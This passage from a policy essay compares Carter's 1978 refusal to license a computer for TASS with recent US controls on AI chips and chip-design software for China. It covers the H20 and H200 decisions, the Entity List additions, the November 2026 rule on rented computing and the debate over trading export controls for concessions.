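Moscow also had broader reasons to be accommodating that year. Time's *Atmosphere of Urgency* reported that Soviet leaders hoped better relations would bring Senate approval of the SALT arms treaty, fewer restrictions on trade and a good climate for the Olympics. Trade as a whole may therefore have somewhat influenced how they treated prisoners. That would support linking trade in general to Soviet conduct, but it would not show that withholding this computer had any particular effect.

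Shcharansky remained in prison until February 11, 1986, when he crossed the Glienicke Bridge into West Berlin in another East-West exchange that included spies. By then the Moscow Games were long over, and a different Soviet leader was in power. In both exchanges Moscow received people it wanted back, which explains the releases better than Carter's refusal of a license months or years earlier.

### Foreign suppliers and the 1979 Act

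GAO criticized foreign policy controls in March 1979, between Carter's refusal and the French contract. It warned that a buyer refused under a control that only the United States applied could buy a comparable product from another country. It also asked what basis the government had for believing that trade controls could support human rights abroad. Official reports did not give the number or value of the licenses refused on foreign policy grounds.

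In September 1978, two months after he blocked the TASS sale, Carter told the departments to consider lost exports and foreign availability when they proposed foreign policy controls. GAO wanted Congress to require the president by law to consider foreign availability. It also recommended a separate "foreign availability evaluator", since nobody seemed responsible for deciding what counted as a comparable product.

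GAO thought an export control could sometimes be justified even when other countries could supply the same goods. It accepted that refusing to sell leg irons could be worth the lost business. A country may not want to supply tools of repression, whatever the result. That reasoning is harder to apply to the TASS computer, a message switch that Soviet courts did not need in order to convict people.

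Later that year the U.S. Congress, in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, adopted much of what GAO had asked for. Section 6 required the president to consider six things before imposing, expanding or extending a foreign policy control:

- the probability that it would achieve its purpose, given foreign availability and other factors;
- whether it fitted American foreign policy, including policy toward the target country;
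- how other countries would react;
- its likely effects on American exports, companies, workers and the country's reputation as a supplier;
- whether the government could enforce it;
- the foreign policy consequences of doing nothing.

The TASS refusal would have done badly on the first and fourth of these if its purpose was to free the dissidents, because a French replacement was foreseeable and an American company stood to lose the order. Enforcement was easy, since officials only had to withhold one license. Carter's best argument would have been that approving the sale the week after the verdicts, following Vance's warning and the protests in Congress, would have suggested that the trials had no consequences.

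Before imposing a control, the president also had to determine that the government had made reasonable efforts through negotiation or other means. He had to notify Congress immediately and report his conclusions on each point. New controls expired after a year unless he extended them. When Commerce refused a single license, it only had to give the applicant its reasons with reference to the six criteria. Under this law, Sperry Univac could have expected a fuller explanation than the White House gave reporters.

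Section 4(c) separately barred controls on goods that were available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and of comparable quality. The president could override it if he determined, on adequate evidence, that the absence of the control would harm foreign policy or national security. Even without an override, a French computer that needed CoCom's consent might not have counted as available "without restriction".

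These rules left the president much freedom, because he had to consider the six points but not satisfy them. In December 1981 President Reagan used the 1979 Act to restrict exports of equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline in response to the repression of Solidarity, the Polish trade union. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. As Appleton recounts, Dresser's French subsidiary still shipped three compressors to the Soviet Union that August, and Reagan lifted the restrictions in November.

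## How far the case applies to controls on AI chips

American presidents still use export licenses to keep technology from rivals and to put pressure on them. Today the main dispute is over which AI chips Nvidia, an American company, may sell to China.

Developers train and run AI models on chips that perform huge numbers of calculations at once. Only a few companies can make them, because the chips contain billions of tiny transistors and need some of the world's most sophisticated factories, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. A country short of these chips can train fewer models and serve fewer users. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses for certain advanced chips bound for China. The aim is to keep the US ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

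### What the 2018 Act permits

Congress rewrote the export law in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) keeps the security and foreign policy grounds for controlling exports that existed under Carter, and it expressly counts protecting human rights as part of foreign policy. A president could therefore still block the sale of a computer in response to a political trial.

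The Act's stated purposes do not include winning trade concessions or raising revenue. "Foreign policy" is a broad term, though, and a president could argue that a trade agreement falls within it.

The law now reflects some of the complaints of the 1970s. Congress declared that controls work best when several countries apply them, and that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. The Commerce Department must have a process for judging whether a comparable foreign product would make a control, or the denial of a license, ineffective. The Act also bars the government from charging a fee to consider a license application.

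### The Xinjiang listings

The closest recent parallel to Carter's motive is the Commerce Department's decision in October 2019 to add 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that exporters need a license to supply. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), issued by the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, names the police authority of the Xinjiang region, 18 local police bureaus, a police college and eight technology companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The bureau said all 28 had been implicated in the repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities.

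The listing covered every item subject to American export rules, and officials would by default deny licenses for nearly all of them. Baker McKenzie's *US government adds 28 Chinese entities associated with human rights violations* said this appeared to be the first time the bureau had used the list in this way against companies accused of abuses.

Like Carter, the bureau made no demand. Its notice did not say what the companies or the police would have to do to get off the list. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, gave a different kind of reason. He said the action would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. Like GAO's defense of the leg-iron ban, that reasoning fits cameras and face recognition well, because the police were using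 such products directly in the abuses.

The motives for the blacklisting may have been mixed. The Commerce Department acted on the eve of trade talks in Washington, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms Over Alleged Human Rights Issues* (2019) noted. Elegant (2019), in *The Trump Administration Blacklisted Chinese A.I. Startups*, treated human rights as the official reason and slower Chinese AI development as a welcome effect. Beijing accused Washington of interfering in its internal affairs, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Entities Listing in the Context of U.S.-China AI Competition*.

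The companies did depend on American suppliers. The Wire China's *Banned But Not Broken* (2020) called the semiconductors cut off by the listing critical components. But Axios' *Scoop* (2021) found from official records that a change to the restrictions was letting SenseTime avoid them. Nobody has shown that the listings changed Chinese policy in Xinjiang. If the aim was only to keep American products out of the surveillance system, the loophole matters more than China's refusal to change its policy.

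### The H20 chip and the design software

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, cutting its performance to fit American limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales anyway, then reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The security reason it gave Nvidia for the halt was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

In late May 2025 Commerce also told the leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licenses to sell it to China. Engineers use this software to lay out a chip's circuits and check them before manufacturing. Chinese vendors sold some of these tools, but not the full range needed for the most advanced chips.

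By then Washington wanted China to ease its controls on rare earths. China had begun requiring licenses for rare earth exports in April, in response to American tariffs, and carmakers elsewhere were running short of the magnets made from them. After talks in London in June, China agreed to review and approve export applications for controlled goods, and the United States agreed to cancel some of its restrictions. Commerce lifted the software rule in early July. When Nvidia announced in mid-July that it could sell the H20 again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip in the talks.

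Unlike Carter in 1978, American officials in 2025 wanted a concession that Beijing could make without loosening its political control, and they had something to give in return. The software episode in particular looks like tactical linkage that worked.

It is less clear who had the leverage. Rare earths had moved more freely before April, so Washington mostly recovered what it had recently lost. In return, it lifted restrictions that it had imposed only that spring. An American could call this a successful trade of one new restriction for another, while a Chinese official could say that withholding magnets had forced Washington to drop a security control.

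### From the H200 to the rule of November 2026

The administration went further with the H200, a much stronger chip. In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026, Commerce began reviewing applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. This decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

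Trump called the payment a tariff. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the H200, and the arrangement sent the chips through the United States, where the government could tax them as imports before they went on to China. The ban on license fees may explain this route, since a tariff is legally separate from a license fee. Whatever its legal standing, the arrangement gave Washington a share of the sale and required no public concession from Beijing.

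Licenses did not quickly lead to deliveries. In July, Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that more Chinese buyers had approval but had received almost nothing. Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) that when the first chips arrived in August, Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from China. But in the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family there.

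By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. It restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval, AsiaOne reported. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China.

The day before, Commerce had restricted another way for Chinese companies to use chips they were not allowed to buy. They could legally rent computing power from data centers abroad that held the chips. The new rule requires a license to rent large blocks of it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), and the companies involved have until February 17, 2027, to get one or cut off access. Exporters also need licenses to send the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see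 a higher risk of diversion. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

Commerce said the rule was meant to keep companies from evading existing restrictions, and it did not state any demand. The timing suggests other motives. Trump left for Asia that day to meet Xi, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observed that he often threatens or imposes technology restrictions before such meetings. It also described Commerce as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Carter, too, had been under pressure from Congress to act.

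If the rule was a bargaining move, it did not produce quick results. The two leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19 but reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The trade truce between the two countries runs until January 10, 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

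Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, reported on November 30 that Nvidia had promised stricter checks and would require firms that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations. Huang had resigned earlier that month over his relationship with a Chinese executive suspected of spying, and the board had reinstated him 11 days later. On December 3 he answered senators' questions about smuggling.

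### Machines made weaker for export

Sperry Univac's altered computer and Nvidia's H20 chip were both compromises, in which the seller weakened the product to make the risk acceptable to officials. In both cases the president blocked the sale anyway.

The H20 shows how much depends on what the seller weakens. Since 2023 the American limits have relied mainly on a score for processing power. To calculate it, officials multiply a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. They also consider how densely the chip packs that power. Nvidia's published specifications give these figures for 8-bit operations:

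| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | Score | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 |

Nvidia had weakened the H20 to about 15 percent of the H100's power by this score, which makes it a poor choice for training a large model. But it is still strong for running a model, because its memory is faster than the H100's. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory again and again, so memory speed can matter more than calculation speed.

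The altered TASS machine left a similar gap, since Soviet operators could still have learned from it. But outsiders can measure the H20, which is no longer possible with the Univac. The H200 is not a parallel, because Nvidia did not weaken it for China.

### Suppliers, allies, substitutes and value

The US government has a much stronger hold on the supply of AI chips than it had on message-switching computers. Nvidia and its main rival, AMD, are both American, while TASS could turn to a French manufacturer. But this gives the government leverage only if it can control where the chips go. AIAIAI.FYI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. That is roughly a million chips if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The estimate is second-hand and the conversion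 is rough, but smuggling on anything like this scale would give China a substantial alternative source of chips.

One suspected way around the controls on AI chips was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. TASS had no comparable option, because a large computer serviced under contract by its maker would have been hard to hide.

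The United States can no longer veto its allies' sales through CoCom, which disbanded in 1994. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives members no veto. The United States instead claims authority over many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. Reagan claimed similar authority over American companies' foreign subsidiaries in 1982, but Dresser's French subsidiary still shipped equipment to the Soviet Union. Chipmakers have more reason to comply today because they need American tools and customers.

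Cooperation is still uneven. Singapore's police joined American agents in checking Megaspeed's sites. But ABC News reported that some members of Congress want to force the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that persuasion has not been enough.

**Substitutes.** China can make AI chips, but in 2025 it could not make nearly enough. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce at most 200,000 that year. Three times that many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, which would narrow the gap if it succeeded. Huawei's plan is weaker evidence than a count of finished chips would be, and these figures do not account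 for differences in quality.

Restrictions may also help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers, as Castellano (2026) argues to investors in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*. OTA had warned that pressure on Moscow might provoke a drive for self-sufficiency, and Beijing's limits on H200 imports look like a similar drive.

Nvidia's licensed sales to China in a single quarter were worth about 350 times the price Time reported for the TASS computer, or roughly 70 times after adjusting for inflation. The chips also matter to a whole industry and possibly to the armed forces, whereas the Univac would mainly have served one agency. These differences make the threat of refusing a license more serious, but also make granting one riskier.

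How much Chinese companies want the chips is a poor guide to how much Beijing would concede for them. Chinese internet companies wanted H200s, but their government held them back from buying. Washington cannot gain much by threatening to withhold a chip that Beijing is already keeping out, though it may gain more by threatening to restrict access to rented computing or design software.

China can also retaliate in a way the Soviet Union did not over TASS. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026, and that its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule.

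### The dispute over trading controls away

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then its senior Democrat, objected to putting security controls up for trade or sale. Krishnamoorthi called the July 2025 decision to let the H20 back on the market inconsistent with the administration's earlier position. The next month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. Moolenaar warned that this would give officials a reason to license technology that strengthened Chinese AI. Krishnamoorthi said it would signal to China and American allies that security principles were negotiable for a fee.

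They argue that a security control should depend on how dangerous the chip is, and that if a chip was too dangerous to sell in April, a shipment of magnets in July did not make it safer. Allies whose own companies would lose sales may also be less willing to join a control that Washington might drop in its next trade deal.

Bessent took the opposite view when he described the H20 as a negotiating chip. On this view, a control is worth more if the government can trade it for something it needs. Rare earths also have military uses, so getting them back could serve American security. Lutnick added that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. This was a reasonable defense of trading the H20, but it does not apply well to the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing score.

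Samuel Huntington's 1978 case for trade pressure was a broader version of this argument. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, offers some current support for it. She told China Money Network that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should negotiate "night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team. If she is right, Beijing sees the controls as harmful and open to negotiation.

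Huang's position differs from both. He wants to sell to China because he thinks the sales themselves help the United States, though he also has a commercial interest in them. In April 2026 he said that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Opponents of the H200 sales wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power, so a better price or a larger concession would not have satisfied them.

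The two uses of a control conflict. To use a control as leverage, Washington must be willing to grant the license if the other side gives it what it wants, but if the product is truly dangerous, Washington must refuse even then. A government can use both kinds of control, but it needs to decide which kind applies to each product and keep to that decision. Washington did not do this with the H20 chip, which it moved from one kind to the other in three months.

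Bargaining can also weaken controls that nobody has formally offered to trade. Bessent complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Commerce and the Justice Department defended the handling of the case in a joint statement, noting that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025. If Trump's explanation is right, concern for relations with China delayed enforcement, and the United States got no stated concession in return.
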